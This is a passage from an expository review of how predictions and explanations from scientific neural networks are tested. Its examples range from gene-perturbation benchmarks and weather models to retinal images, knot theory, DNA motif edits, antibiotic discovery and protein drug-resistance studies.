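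Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tested the networks on perturbations of genes that were not perturbed in the training data. No network consistently did better than predicting the average result of all the training perturbations. The best method was a linear model that used results from perturbing genes in another cell type. Pretraining on large collections of unperturbed cells gave only a small benefit. The study used just four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, and didn't exclude perturbations that might have failed.

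*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (2025), by Miller and colleagues, argues that the poor results come largely from the metrics. Many genes hardly respond to a given perturbation, so predicting the average can score well if all genes count equally. Miller and colleagues prefer metrics that clearly separate good predictions from uninformative ones, such as an error that gives more weight to the genes that respond. *Diversity by Design* (2025) reports that giving these genes more weight during training also improves networks' predictions.

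*Systema* (Viñas Torné et al., 2025) points to a different flaw. Perturbed cells can differ from untreated cells in similar ways whichever gene was perturbed, and a model can score well by learning only this shared difference. On ten datasets, simple averages did about as well as three established networks. *Benchmarking perturbation predictions* (Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze, 2025) discusses both proposals and notes that scoring only the most affected genes leaves out the genes that don't respond. A model would lose no points for wrongly predicting changes in those genes.

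Someone choosing an experiment mainly needs to know which genes will respond and in which direction. *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including three baselines, on these questions. When the models predicted how cells from new donors would respond, all nine had correlations above 0.9 with the measured changes. But only about 35% of the 50 genes they predicted would change most were among the 50 that did. When two genes were perturbed together, the models got the direction of the largest changes wrong 36% of the time if neither gene had appeared in the training perturbations, and 23% of the time if both had. Some models got the direction of a drug's effects right about 81% of the time but predicted changes less than a third as large as the real ones.

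*A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) identifies an error in how researchers often count the genes that respond to a perturbation. Many models predict one average profile for each perturbation. Evaluation software copies this profile to match the number of real cells, and a statistical test then treats the copies as independent. With 100 copies and 100 untreated cells, this multiplies the test statistic by about 7.6, so tiny predicted effects can look significant. In a comparison designed to reduce this problem, the best method overall was a random forest that used Gene Ontology, a database of what biologists know about each gene. All methods used their default settings, so tuning might change the ranking. If the result holds, existing knowledge about genes is currently more useful for this task than a more complicated network.

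### Disturbing a weather model

Pangu-Weather is a neural network that takes the state of the atmosphere and predicts its state some hours later. Repeating this step produces a longer forecast. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2024) gave Pangu-Weather four disturbances whose consequences meteorologists understand, to test whether it had learned physics. They added each disturbance to average conditions for a season, which are much smoother than the weather on any real day.

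A steady source of heat in the tropics produced the pattern of winds that theory predicts, with waves spreading toward the poles. A disturbance in the jet stream over the North Pacific grew into realistic storms with fronts. When the researchers changed only the pressure field in one place, the winds adjusted to balance it within about six hours. Weak areas of low pressure over the Atlantic grew into hurricanes if they started deep enough, but not if the researchers removed all moisture from the air. Nobody can run these experiments on the real atmosphere, so the researchers compared the results with theory and physical models.

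Selz and Craig (2023) got a contrary result from the same network in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* Very small disturbances should grow quickly at first, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather, but in Pangu-Weather they did not grow this way. When the disturbances were as large as the usual errors in measuring the atmosphere, the network mostly agreed with a physical model.

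Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, removed the strongest tropical cyclones from the training data of another network, FourCastNet. The network then underestimated the most intense storms. It did much better when the training data still included strong storms from another ocean, so it could apply what it had learned to a new region but not to storms stronger than any in its training data.

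### Why some simulated experiments work better

A simulated experiment can be unreliable even when the edit is small. Changing one letter of DNA is a very precise edit that laboratories can also make in real cells, but Enformer often predicted the wrong direction of effect because its training data contained so little information about the effects of single letters.

Pangu-Weather's training data contained no deliberate interventions either. It probably did better because its input describes most of what determines the weather a few hours later. The later state can't have caused the earlier one, and there are few hidden common causes, so the network comes fairly close to meeting the back-door criterion. Data on a cell's gene activity at a single moment don't show which changes came first, and they leave out much of what controls the genes.

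When hidden causes are likely, the training data should include interventions or variation that is close to random. Genetic differences between people partly meet this requirement, since chance determines which of a parent's two copies a child inherits. But children inherit long stretches of DNA at once, so the data may show that a stretch matters without showing which letter is responsible. Experiments that perturb one gene at a time avoid this problem, which may be why results from another cell type helped so much in the study by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues. However, these experiments directly reveal only the effects of the genes they perturb.

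It also matters whether the other variables can adjust after the edit. When Hakim and Masanam changed only the pressure, they created a state that the atmosphere would not stay in, but the network predicted the whole next state, so the winds could adjust. A network that predicts only a patient's risk of death does not update the other inputs after one is edited.

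## Turning a model's explanation into a testable claim

A simulated experiment at least gives a definite prediction. An attribution score or a heat map usually doesn't. Suppose a network predicts how many leukemia cells a drug will kill, and gene A gets the highest score. If a biologist silenced gene A and the drug killed more cells, fewer cells or the same number, someone could reconcile any of these results with the score. Researchers have to add several details before an experiment can refute anything:

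| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| What to change | Silence gene A with CRISPRi |
| What to compare it with | Cells from the same batch that get the same treatment, aimed at no gene |
| Direction and size | The drug kills at least 20 percentage points fewer cells |
| Conditions | One named leukemia cell line, one dose, 48 hours |
| Result that would refute it | A 95% interval for the drop that lies entirely below 20 points |

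The network can supply some parts of a testable claim. Setting gene A to zero in the input gives a predicted direction and size for the change in drug response, which an experiment can test. The size matters because a large enough experiment would detect some effect of silencing almost any gene, so the claim that gene A "affects" the drug response is nearly impossible to refute. If researchers don't state the experimental conditions in advance, they can dismiss a failed experiment by saying they used the wrong cells.

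Hu and colleagues, like Duede, want the test to be independent of the analysis that suggested the hypothesis and, where possible, of the model. Running the network again without gene A would therefore not count as such a test.

### A heat map checked against a stain

Schuhmacher, Schörner and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Falsifiable Explanations of Machine Learning Models*, proposed a formal definition of a testable explanation, which they published in a journal the next year. An ordinary classifier turns data x into a label y. In their framework, it also produces an interpretable output h, such as a heat map:

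$$f(x) = (y, h)$$

The explanation is a falsifiable hypothesis that connects h with the physical sample the data came from, so a heat map alone is not an explanation. The hypothesis has to concern the sample because researchers can examine a sample in new ways, whereas looking at the same picture again adds little.

Schuhmacher and colleagues' example uses thin slices of bowel tissue, 100 with cancer and 100 without. An infrared microscope records 427 channels at every pixel without altering the tissue. The network learned only from labels for whole samples. It first gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1, then computes the diagnosis from the resulting map alone. The researchers hypothesized that the bright areas of the map were tumor and tissue associated with it. To test this, they stained three of the slices with dyes that make tumors visible, and a pathologist marked the tumor areas.

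They measured the overlap between the bright area A and the marked area B with the Dice score:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

All three slices had Dice scores above 0.5, which Schuhmacher and colleagues consider good agreement. The score is hard to judge by itself, because a map that was bright everywhere would score 0.67 if tumor filled half the slice. Better evidence is that the bright areas consistently lay inside the marked ones. At a score of 0.5, a map like that would cover a third of the marked area. So the bright areas seemed to be tumor, but the network left much of the tumor dark. Schuhmacher and colleagues think this may be partly because the infrared slides made the stained tissue harder to mark accurately.

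They also trained a version of the network on ordinary stained images, and its maps had an average Dice score of 0.58. A standard attribution method applied to another network scored 0.54. Neither result meets their definition of a test, because the stained image was already the network's input.

The tumor hypothesis isn't causal, since the stain only shows where the tumor is. Axel Mosig, one of the researchers, says in Ruhr University Bochum's *How artificial intelligence can explain its decisions* (2022) that he hopes to use the approach to distinguish tumor subtypes that need different treatments.

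### The standards of science

Mosig and the philosopher Florian Boge have since argued that explanations of AI models should meet the same standards as other scientific explanations. In *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* (2024), they object that researchers usually ask experts whether a heat map looks reasonable, because an expert's opinion doesn't settle whether a scientific explanation is right.

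Scurvy shows why explanations matter even when a treatment works. James Lind's 18th-century experiment established that lemons cure the disease, but not which part of the lemon mattered. For more than a century afterward, the cure sometimes failed because people boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced the lemons with limes. Nobody understood these failures until chemists identified vitamin C in the 1930s.

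Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, compare untested explanations of AI models to "just so stories" in evolutionary biology, where someone can invent a use for almost any trait. They require a hypothesis to be precise enough that researchers can specify what would count against it. They don't insist on a single decisive refutation, though. They prefer to compare rival hypotheses, using a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains a new result E:

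$$\frac{P(H \mid E) - P(H \mid \text{not } E)}{P(H \mid E) + P(H \mid \text{not } E)}$$

Suppose a heat map seems equally likely to be highlighting tumor (H) or merely bright pixels (H′). A stain would match the map with probability 0.9 under H and 0.1 under H′. A match then raises the probability of H to 90%, a mismatch lowers it to 10%, and the measure is 0.8. If a match were equally likely under both hypotheses, the probability of H would stay at 50% and the measure would be zero. A good test therefore checks for a result that is much more likely under one hypothesis than the other.

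Their best example comes from pharmacology. Feldmann and colleagues trained forests of decision trees to distinguish compounds that act on two particular proteins from compounds that act on only one. For some compounds, Shapley values highlighted a group of atoms that makes up caffeine. The models also wrongly classified almost all the single-protein compounds that contained caffeine, which is good evidence that they relied on that structure. The researchers then found an older study in which a different set of caffeine-based compounds acted on both proteins.

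Boge and Mosig conclude that a link between caffeine and the double action is the only reasonable explanation left. This seems too strong, because compounds that all contain caffeine can't show what happens without it, and the misclassified compounds show that caffeine isn't always enough. Boge and Mosig do suggest making the missing comparison by altering the caffeine part or testing diverse compounds with and without it.

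A more serious objection is that these tests don't test the explanation of the model. Caffeine could cause the double action even if the models had relied on some other part that caffeine compounds tend to share. If the hypothesis failed, the fault could be in the model, the attribution method or the chemist's interpretation of the scores. The explanation may also come mostly from background knowledge. Boge and Mosig admit this about a network that identifies a subtype of bowel cancer. Its heat maps highlighted mucus-rich areas, which biologists already connected with the subtype. Since researchers used this connection to interpret the maps, it can't also serve as a test of the interpretation.

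A successful experiment doesn't show why the model made its predictions, so the objection is correct on that point. To learn whether the model relied on caffeine, researchers have to edit the model's inputs. But a pharmacologist who wants to design a drug needs to know what caffeine does, and only an experiment on compounds can show that. Researchers need both tests if they make claims about both caffeine's effects and the model's reliance on it.

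### When a prediction is right for another reason

Suppose a network ranks candidate antibiotics by how likely they are to kill a bacterium, and an attribution method highlights a particular ring of atoms in the top-ranked compounds. A laboratory tests 100 high-scoring compounds with the ring and 100 low-scoring compounds without it. It also tests an otherwise identical copy of each compound, with the ring removed from the high-scoring ones and added to the low-scoring ones. The table shows the share of compounds that would kill the bacterium if the ring is irrelevant and if it matters. "High" and "low" refer to the score of the original compound.

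| Compounds | Hit rate if the ring is irrelevant | Hit rate if the ring matters |
|---|---|---|
| High score, with ring (originals) | 30% | 30% |
| High score, ring removed | 29% | 6% |
| Low score, ring added | 3% | 15% |
| Low score, without ring (originals) | 2% | 2% |

The originals have the same hit rates in both columns. Comparing 30% with 2% shows that the network predicts well, but not whether the ring causes the higher hit rate, because the two sets probably differ in many other ways. Testing this requires comparing the originals with their own copies. If removing the ring lowers the hit rate from 30% to 6%, the ring matters.

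If the rate falls only to 29%, the 95% interval for the drop is about −12 to 14 points if the two groups are treated as separate samples. That result would refute a claim that the ring adds at least 15 points, but not a claim that it adds five.

Sorting existing compounds into the four groups would be cheaper, but it could hide a real effect of the ring. Suppose the ring and some other group of atoms each raise the hit rate to 30%, and the network has learned both facts. Its high-scoring compounds without the ring have the other group, so 30% of them work too, and the ring appears to make no difference among high-scoring compounds. The score depends on both the ring and the other group, so comparing compounds with similar scores adjusts for a collider.

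Even the edited copies need controls, because removing a ring makes a molecule smaller and often less oily, and oiliness might help a compound enter bacteria. Chemists could replace the ring with a different group of similar size and oiliness. If the ring itself matters, the hit rate should fall to about 6%, but if oiliness is the cause, it should stay near 30%. They could also remove a part that the attribution method scored near zero. If that lowers the hit rate just as much, the compounds may stop working after losing any large piece. The people who measure the results shouldn't know which compounds are which.

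The researchers can also run the network on the copies. If the scores stay high without the ring, the attribution method misdescribed the network, regardless of the laboratory results.

### New data and many candidates

Tests of predictions also vary in strength. *Beyond Permeability Prediction* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ranks five levels of evidence for models that predict which membranes will separate gases well. The weakest is a test on a random held-out sample from the same dataset, where near-duplicates of the training materials can inflate the score. The next three are tests on unfamiliar materials or laboratories, checks against physical simulations, and tests on newly made membranes. The strongest is a test under realistic operating conditions. A model could pass all five even if its explanation were wrong, because none of them requires changing the feature that supposedly explains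 a membrane's performance.

Lin and colleagues also want researchers to keep failures, such as brittle films, in their data. The same advice applies to the ring experiment. If chemists can't make some of the copies and leave those compounds out of the count, the remaining pairs may give a misleading answer.

Testing many candidates can also produce false positives. A researcher who tested 2,478 irrelevant features, as many as Goodfire's candidate measures of fragment length, would expect about 124 to pass at the 5% level by chance. The top-ranked candidates tend to look better than they are, because some rank highly by luck. Researchers therefore need one dataset for choosing hypotheses and a different one for testing them.

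### From eye photographs to blood vessels

Neural networks can tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, which ophthalmologists normally can't do. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021) describes a network trained on 84,743 photographs. It had an AUC of 0.93 on pictures from the same collection, and correctly classified 78.6% of 252 photographs from another source. In that second set, its accuracy was 85.4% for healthy eyes but only 69.4% for eyes with disease of the fovea, the area of sharpest vision. This suggests that the network used the fovea, but doesn't show what differs there between men and women.

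Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, went from a similar network to features that people can measure:

1. They trained a network to classify sex from retinal photographs.
2. They studied visualizations of what the network responded to and wrote down 14 hypotheses about differences between male and female eyes.
3. They tested all 14 on an independent dataset, and nine showed significant differences.
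4. They tested those nine on another new dataset, and five held up.
5. They taught the features to 26 ophthalmologists, who had done no better than guessing before.

In male eyes, the blood vessels had a greater total length, more branches and more nodes, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker. After the training, the ophthalmologists improved by 2.63 standard deviations, a very large effect.

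If every test had a 5% chance of passing a false hypothesis, a false one would pass both rounds about once in 400 attempts. With 14 hypotheses, that averages 0.035 false positives, so chance is unlikely to explain five successes. The five aren't separate discoveries, though, because longer vessels usually have more branches and nodes. The four that failed the second round may have been flukes, or real differences too small to detect in the new data.

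The two rounds support a claim about eyes, but they don't show that the network used these features. To test that, researchers would have to edit the vessels in the photographs and run the network again. The rounds also don't show why the vessels differ, which could have to do with hormones, body size or blood pressure. To judge how much the network helped, it would also be useful to know how many of 14 hypotheses written without it would have passed.

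### A conjecture that proof could settle

The knot study that Duede discusses followed a similar path but ended in a proof. After attribution had pointed to three geometric quantities, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, conjectured that there are constants c₁ and c₂ for which every hyperbolic knot K satisfies

$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| < c_1\,\text{vol}(K) + c_2$$

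Here σ is the signature, slope is the natural slope, and vol is the volume of the space around the knot in hyperbolic geometry. This claim is already testable because it sets a limit on how far apart two quantities can be for a specified set of knots.

The conjecture agreed with several large collections of knots. The researchers found its counterexamples by deliberately constructing knots of a special form, and then proved this version:

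$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| \le c\,\frac{\text{vol}(K)}{\text{inj}(K)^3}$$

The new quantity, inj, is the injectivity radius, which is small when the space around the knot contains very short loops. The theorem covers every hyperbolic knot, so no new collection of these knots can contradict it. The retinal findings could still fail at another clinic. But scientists can copy the search for counterexamples by testing a hypothesis where it seems most likely to fail, not just on more cases like the old ones.

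### How often researchers run such tests

*Artificial Intelligence for Multi-omics Breast Cancer Subtype Prediction and Discovery* (Pilodiya, Noori Hoshyar and colleagues, 2026) reviews models that combine several kinds of molecular data. Of 59 studies that trained a model to predict known subtypes, 22 used an attribution or feature-importance method, and 25 checked whether the results were biologically plausible, for instance by looking for known groups of genes. Only two examined the selected biology in outside data, and only one tested whether its explanations were stable, faithful to the model or robust. Some studies may have done such tests without reporting them.

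Plausibility is an especially weak test here. In 57 of the 59 studies, a standard method assigned the subtypes from the activity of a fixed set of genes. All 57 gave the model gene activity as an input, and none reported leaving those genes out. If an attribution method ranked those genes highest, the ranking might only reflect how the subtypes were defined, and a search for known cancer biology among them would probably still find it. Testing on new patients wouldn't solve this problem, and Pilodiya and colleagues found only one study that tested its complete model on a separate group of patients.

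Other areas of cancer research have the same weakness. Boge and Mosig found that explanations of networks that examine tissue images are often testable in principle, but researchers had not systematically tested them. *Deep learning–based automated detection of oral squamous cell carcinoma in histopathological images* (2026) acknowledges that nobody measured how well its plausible-looking heat maps matched the tumors.

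Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, propose grading interpretation methods on five tiers:

1. The model predicts well, and the interpretation describes it accurately and is useful for the task.
2. Independent experts can check the output efficiently, without being swayed by how convincing it looks.
3. The output is stable and means the same thing to everyone who uses it.
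4. The method works on many datasets, including some where the right answer is known.
5. New experiments confirm what the method suggested.

For the second tier, they recommend blinded reviews with negative controls. In a study of an inherited heart disease, biologists judged a mix of top-ranked, middle-ranked and random gene interactions without knowing which were which. This is a good defense against just-so stories, because an expert who finds the random interactions equally convincing is responding to something other than the evidence.

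Sanchez and Yu graded four methods, and only two got the top grade on the fifth tier, which calls for new experiments. These were generative causal testing, which uses newly written stories to test hypotheses about brain regions, and iterative random forests, which look for features that decision trees repeatedly use together. The grade for iterative random forests is less secure. In fruit flies, 16 of the method's 20 leading gene interactions had experimental support, but from experiments already in the literature. In the heart study, laboratory experiments confirmed four of five suggestions, which is encouraging, but with so few tests the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 28% to 99%. Yu also helped develop all four methods, so grades from someone else would be useful.

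## Laboratory tests in genetics, chemistry and cell biology

A few research groups have run laboratory experiments to test claims derived from trained neural networks. Several of these experiments succeeded, but each tested only some of the claims.

### BPNet and the Nanog motifs

In *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) trained BPNet to predict where four transcription factors (Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4) attach to DNA in mouse embryonic stem cells. They measured binding with ChIP-nexus, in which an enzyme digests the DNA up to the edge of the attached protein, showing the protein's position with almost single-letter precision. The data covered 147,974 stretches of DNA, each 1,000 letters long, and the team held out three chromosomes for the final test. On these, BPNet predicted where binding peaks within a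 stretch about as well as a repeat of the experiment did. It was worse at predicting the total amount of binding, with a rank correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.94 between repeats.

To explain the predictions, the team scored every DNA letter with DeepLIFT. A program called TF-MoDISco then collected the high-scoring pieces, lined up similar ones and averaged them into 51 motifs. Eighteen of these were unusually long, mostly because they came from retrotransposons, sequences that have copied themselves around the genome. One large group of retrotransposons accounted for 83% of the most common distances between pairs of motifs, so counting common distances would mostly have revealed which sequences had been copied.

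The team instead ran simulated experiments. They inserted motif A into random DNA and recorded the predicted binding there, h_A. Then they added motif B at a distance of d letters, recorded the new prediction h_AB, and computed

$$\text{effect of B on A at distance } d = \frac{h_{AB}}{h_A}$$

A ratio of 2 would mean that B doubles the predicted binding at A. The researchers calculated this ratio for many distances and pairs of motifs, and got similar patterns when they removed motifs from real sequences.

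Avsec and colleagues tested BPNet's predictions at one place on chromosome 10 that has a Sox2 motif and, about 120 letters away, a Nanog motif. They used CRISPR gene editing to change two letters in one motif or the other, made three cell lines with each edit, and measured binding again. BPNet had predicted all of the results. Without the Sox2 motif, Sox2 no longer attached there, and Nanog binding almost disappeared nearby and also fell at the intact Nanog motif. Without the Nanog motif, Nanog binding fell there and in the surrounding area, but Sox2 binding didn't noticeably change.

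| Hypothesis from BPNet | Did the CRISPR edits test it? |
|---|---|
| A Sox2 motif helps Nanog bind | Yes, at one place |
| A Nanog motif does not help Sox2 bind | Yes, at the same place |
| A Nanog motif helps more Nanog bind nearby | Yes, at the same place |
| Nanog binds best when motifs are a multiple of about 10.5 letters apart | No, because the edits left all distances unchanged |
| A joint Oct4-Sox2 motif helps other proteins bind up to about 150 letters away | No |

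The abstract mentions the 10.5-letter pattern and the one-way cooperation in the same sentence as the CRISPR validation, so a reader could easily think the edits tested both.

Other evidence supports the 10.5-letter pattern. Nanog motifs in the mouse genome tend to lie at multiples of this distance from one another, and measured Nanog binding is higher at those distances. But this evidence is observational, and BPNet learned from the same binding data. Inserting five letters between two motifs, as suggested earlier for InfluenceNet, would test the spacing directly.

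Even that experiment might not show why the spacing matters. Avsec and colleagues offer two explanations. Nanog proteins may touch each other or their partners when they sit on the same side of the DNA. Or Nanog may attach to DNA that is wound around a nucleosome, a spool of proteins that leaves only one side of the DNA exposed. Five extra letters should weaken binding in either case. Repeating the measurement on DNA without nucleosomes could help distinguish the two explanations.

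### Changing the distance between motifs

Julia Zeitlinger's laboratory at the Stowers Institute, which had helped develop BPNet, later did change the distance between motifs, though for different proteins. In *Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model*, Dalal, McAnany and colleagues (2025) studied the Hippo pathway, which helps cells in an early mouse embryo respond to being on the inside or the outside. In the outer cells the pathway is off, which lets the protein YAP1 enter the nucleus and attach to DNA through another protein, TEAD4.

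The team trained a BPNet model on ChIP-nexus data for TEAD4, YAP1 and three other proteins in trophoblast stem cells, which correspond to the embryo's outer layer. The data covered 187,775 stretches of DNA. Attribution scores and simulated insertions suggested that a motif for the protein TFAP2C helps TEAD4 and YAP1 bind from up to about 150 letters away. The model predicted that this motif would increase their binding more than 2.5-fold when the motifs were close, while a single TEAD motif would increase TFAP2C binding less than 1.5-fold. It did not predict that CDX2 or GATA3 would help YAP1 bind, although both proteins are essential to these cells, so the hypothesis about TFAP2C was fairly specific.

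Dalal and colleagues tested how the distance between the TEAD and TFAP2C motifs affects enhancers, stretches of DNA that raise a gene's activity when proteins attach to them. They placed each enhancer next to a gene for a light-producing enzyme, so that more light meant a more active enhancer. To change the distance, they disabled the TEAD motif with a few mutations and recreated it elsewhere. In an enhancer near the gene *Rin3*, they moved it from 20 to 60 letters away from the TFAP2C motif, and activity fell. In two other enhancers they moved the motifs closer together, and activity rose.

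All three changes went in the predicted direction. Random guessing would get all three right one time in eight. The team then used CRISPR to make the *Rin3* change in the cells' own DNA. TEAD4 binding and two standard signs of enhancer activity fell there, while other enhancers stayed the same.

This is much better evidence for a rule about distance than breaking a motif would be. But moving a motif also changes the DNA letters around it and its distance from everything else in the enhancer. A useful control would be to disable the TFAP2C motif and then move the TEAD motif by the same amount. If only the distance from TFAP2C matters, the move should now have little effect.

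The network also highlighted a double motif, which consists of two TEAD motifs a fixed distance apart. Biologists had found it several times before but often overlooked it because its sequence varies. When the team replaced a single TEAD motif with a strong double motif in an enhancer near *Cited2*, activity rose more than eightfold. They also tried a weak double motif, for which the model predicted less TEAD4 binding than for the original, and activity still rose about 1.9-fold. This doesn't contradict the model, which predicts binding rather than activity, but it shows that predicted binding can be a poor guide to enhancer activity.

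In the most demanding experiment, Dalal and colleagues tried to strengthen an enhancer near the gene *Ezr*. This is usually harder than breaking one, because a new sequence can have unexpected side effects. They used the model to design a double motif that should increase TEAD4 binding, and wrote it into the cells' DNA. Binding increased as predicted, and *Ezr* became moderately more active. They then added the edited cells to mouse embryos. *Ezr* activity rose in edited cells that joined the outer layer, where YAP1 is in the nucleus, but not in those that ended up inside.

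How TFAP2C helps TEAD4 remains untested. The distances between the two proteins are too long and flexible for them to need direct contact, so the team suspects that nucleosomes are involved. The team's idea that two TEAD4 proteins bind each other weakly and briefly at the double motif comes mainly from a physical simulation of the molecules.

### Weak motifs with strong neighbors

A protein usually binds less strongly to a motif that differs from its preferred sequence. These low-affinity motifs are hard to find because millions of similar sequences do nothing. In *Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility*, Weilert, Brennan and colleagues (2026) used neural networks to find the ones that have an effect. A 2025 preprint of the study, *Widespread low-affinity motifs enhance chromatin accessibility and regulatory potential in mESCs*, describes the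 same gene edits, so the two papers are not separate confirmations.

The main network, a ChromBPNet model, was trained on 154,827 stretches of DNA from mouse embryonic stem cells to predict how accessible DNA is to proteins. After using attribution to locate the motifs, the team compared two simulated effects for each. The isolation score is the change in predicted accessibility from inserting the motif into random DNA, and the context score is the change from destroying the motif in its natural surroundings. The predicted effect was greater in natural surroundings, by about 35% for strong Oct4-Sox2 motifs and about 300% for weak ones.

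Weilert and colleagues concluded that weak motifs depend on their neighbors. The model predicted that two motifs within about 200 DNA letters of each other have a greater combined effect than the sum of their separate effects, and that this cooperation is strongest within 70 letters.

One experiment used an enhancer near the gene *Akr1cl* that contains two identical Sox2 motifs. One is close to a third Sox2 motif and two Klf4 motifs, and the other is farther from these. Destroying the isolated motif lowered accessibility slightly, while destroying the one with close neighbors lowered it more than threefold. Destroying the motif with close neighbors also stopped Sox2 from binding to the isolated one, but Sox2 still bound to the motif with close neighbors when the isolated one was destroyed.

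Since the two motifs are identical, their own strength can't explain the difference. But their positions differ in other ways besides their neighbors, such as how central each one is in the accessible region. Researchers could test whether the neighbors are responsible by destroying the Klf4 motifs and checking whether the nearby Sox2 motif loses its advantage.

For the second experiment, the team returned to the site on chromosome 10 that the BPNet study had edited, where they had since noticed a weak Oct4-Sox2 motif near the strong Sox2 motif. They destroyed the weak motif, the strong one or both. Losing the weak motif alone significantly reduced accessibility, and the combined effect of the two motifs exceeded the sum of their separate effects.

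Weilert and colleagues report that the sizes of the effects at both places "differed slightly" from the predictions. The experiments therefore support the model's predictions about the direction of the effects and which motif matters more, but not the exact sizes it predicted.

The team also looked at a published experiment in which Oct4 levels in cells fell over 15 hours. Enhancers whose Oct4-Sox2 motif had cooperating neighbors lost accessibility faster than enhancers where the motif was alone. This comparison covers many more sites than the gene edits. But the neighbors weren't assigned at random, so the two groups may differ in other ways, although the team accounted for some possible confounders.

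Some conclusions about mechanism still depend on the network. For example, Weilert and colleagues reject the idea that two proteins must both be present to remove a nucleosome, because the model predicts some accessibility from each motif alone. The edits on chromosome 10 can check that prediction for only one pair of motifs. In the preprint, they acknowledge that the laboratory tests covered only a few places, and that changing several motifs at once may take a network outside the conditions it was trained for. They also write in the preprint's introduction that these networks accurately learn the motifs that "causally drive accessibility", but the journal version's introduction omits this statement.

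### A class of antibiotics

In December 2023, Felix Wong and colleagues at MIT published a search for new antibiotics. They tested whether 39,312 compounds stop the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of serious infections, and used the results to train graph neural networks, which represent a molecule as atoms joined by bonds. Such a network gives the probability that a new molecule is antibacterial, as the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates* explains. Wong's team ran the networks on 12,076,365 compounds and used other networks to predict which would harm human cells.

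For the high-scoring compounds, they looked for a "rationale", a small part of the molecule that gets a high score by itself. A molecule has far too many possible parts to try them all, so they used Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to choose moves. In a typical version, the program works like this:

1. Start with the whole molecule and list the pieces at its edge that can come off without splitting the rest in two.
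2. Remove one of them, usually one that led to high scores in earlier attempts, but sometimes one that the search has neglected.
3. Repeat until the remaining part is small, and run the network on it.
4. Credit the resulting score to every removal along the way, then start again from the whole molecule.

A common rule for step 2 is to choose the removal with the highest value of

$$Q + cR\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

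Q is the average final score of earlier attempts that made this removal (zero if there were none), and R is the network's score immediately after the removal. The program has tried this removal n times and made N attempts in total from this point. The constant c controls how much the program explores.

Suppose c is 1 and the program has made nine attempts. It removed a side chain eight times, with Q = 0.8 and R = 0.85, which gives a value of about 1.08. It removed a ring once, with Q and R both 0.1, which gives 0.25. A third kind of removal, which it has never tried, has R = 0.6 and a value of 1.8, so the program tries that next. If the results are poor, Q stays low and the program soon returns to removing the side chain.

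In MDedge's *How New MRSA Antibiotic Cracked AI's Black Box*, Wong said the method can find the substructure that is "causative instead of just correlated" with high antibiotic activity. This is reasonable as a claim about the network's score, since the search tests how changing the molecule affects that score. But it shows only that the substructure is enough for a high score. The molecule might score just as well without it if another part has the same effect. The small fragments may also be unlike the complete molecules in the training data. The search involves no bacteria, so it can't show what kills them.

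The team then bought and tested 283 compounds. Those with a proposed substructure were active against *S. aureus* more often than those without. Compounds from one class reduced the number of drug-resistant *S. aureus* (MRSA) in mice about tenfold, in both skin infections and deeper ones.

The higher hit rate is good evidence that rationales help chemists choose which compounds to test. It is weaker evidence about what the substructure does, because this comparison did not involve changing only the substructure in a compound, as the four-group experiment described earlier did.

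Later laboratory work suggested that the compounds kill bacteria by disrupting the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane, which the cell needs to produce energy. The networks could not have supplied this mechanism, because their training data recorded only whether bacteria grew. A chemist could have learned from the rationale which part of the molecule to study, but not what that part does to the membrane.

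### AKR1C3 and drug resistance

The network ProteinTalks works with the proteins inside cancer cells. Sun, Qian and colleagues, in *A perturbation proteomics-based foundation model for virtual cell construction*, trained it on more than 38 million protein measurements from breast cancer cells that they had deliberately disturbed. It is based on a neural ordinary differential equation, in which a network learns how fast each quantity changes:

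$$\frac{dz}{dt} = f(z, t)$$

Here z describes the cell's state, and f is the network. A computer starts from one state and adds up many small changes to predict a later state. This gives the model information about order in time, which Geneformer and scGPT lacked because they learned from single snapshots of cells.

SHAP scores pointed to the protein AKR1C3 as a contributor to drug resistance, and silencing its gene supported this. Because silencing is an intervention, it gives stronger evidence of AKR1C3's role than the scores do. But AKR1C3 was already a likely candidate, so the result is weaker evidence that SHAP is good at finding such proteins.

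Two studies from 2021 had linked AKR1C3 to drug resistance. *The role of AKR1 family in tamoxifen resistant invasive lobular breast cancer* reported that extra AKR1C3 made sensitive breast cancer cells harder to kill with tamoxifen, and that removing it from resistant cells made them easier to kill. *Aldo-Keto Reductase 1C3 Mediates Chemotherapy Resistance in Esophageal Adenocarcinoma via ROS Detoxification* found that silencing the gene in esophageal cancer cells increased the number that died after cisplatin treatment.

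A model that recovers a known resistance protein is only somewhat reassuring, because SHAP produces a long list and a biologist choosing from it would naturally notice a familiar name. The experiment could then succeed because of what the biologist knew, even if the rest of the list were useless.

Judging the method requires knowing how many proteins the team silenced and how many of those had no effect. Suppose that silencing a randomly chosen protein makes cancer cells more sensitive to a drug 10% of the time. If the team tested only AKR1C3, a success would be fairly informative. If they tested ten proteins, they would have a 65% chance of at least one success even if they had chosen the proteins at random. Also silencing some low-ranked proteins would show the actual success rate without help from SHAP.

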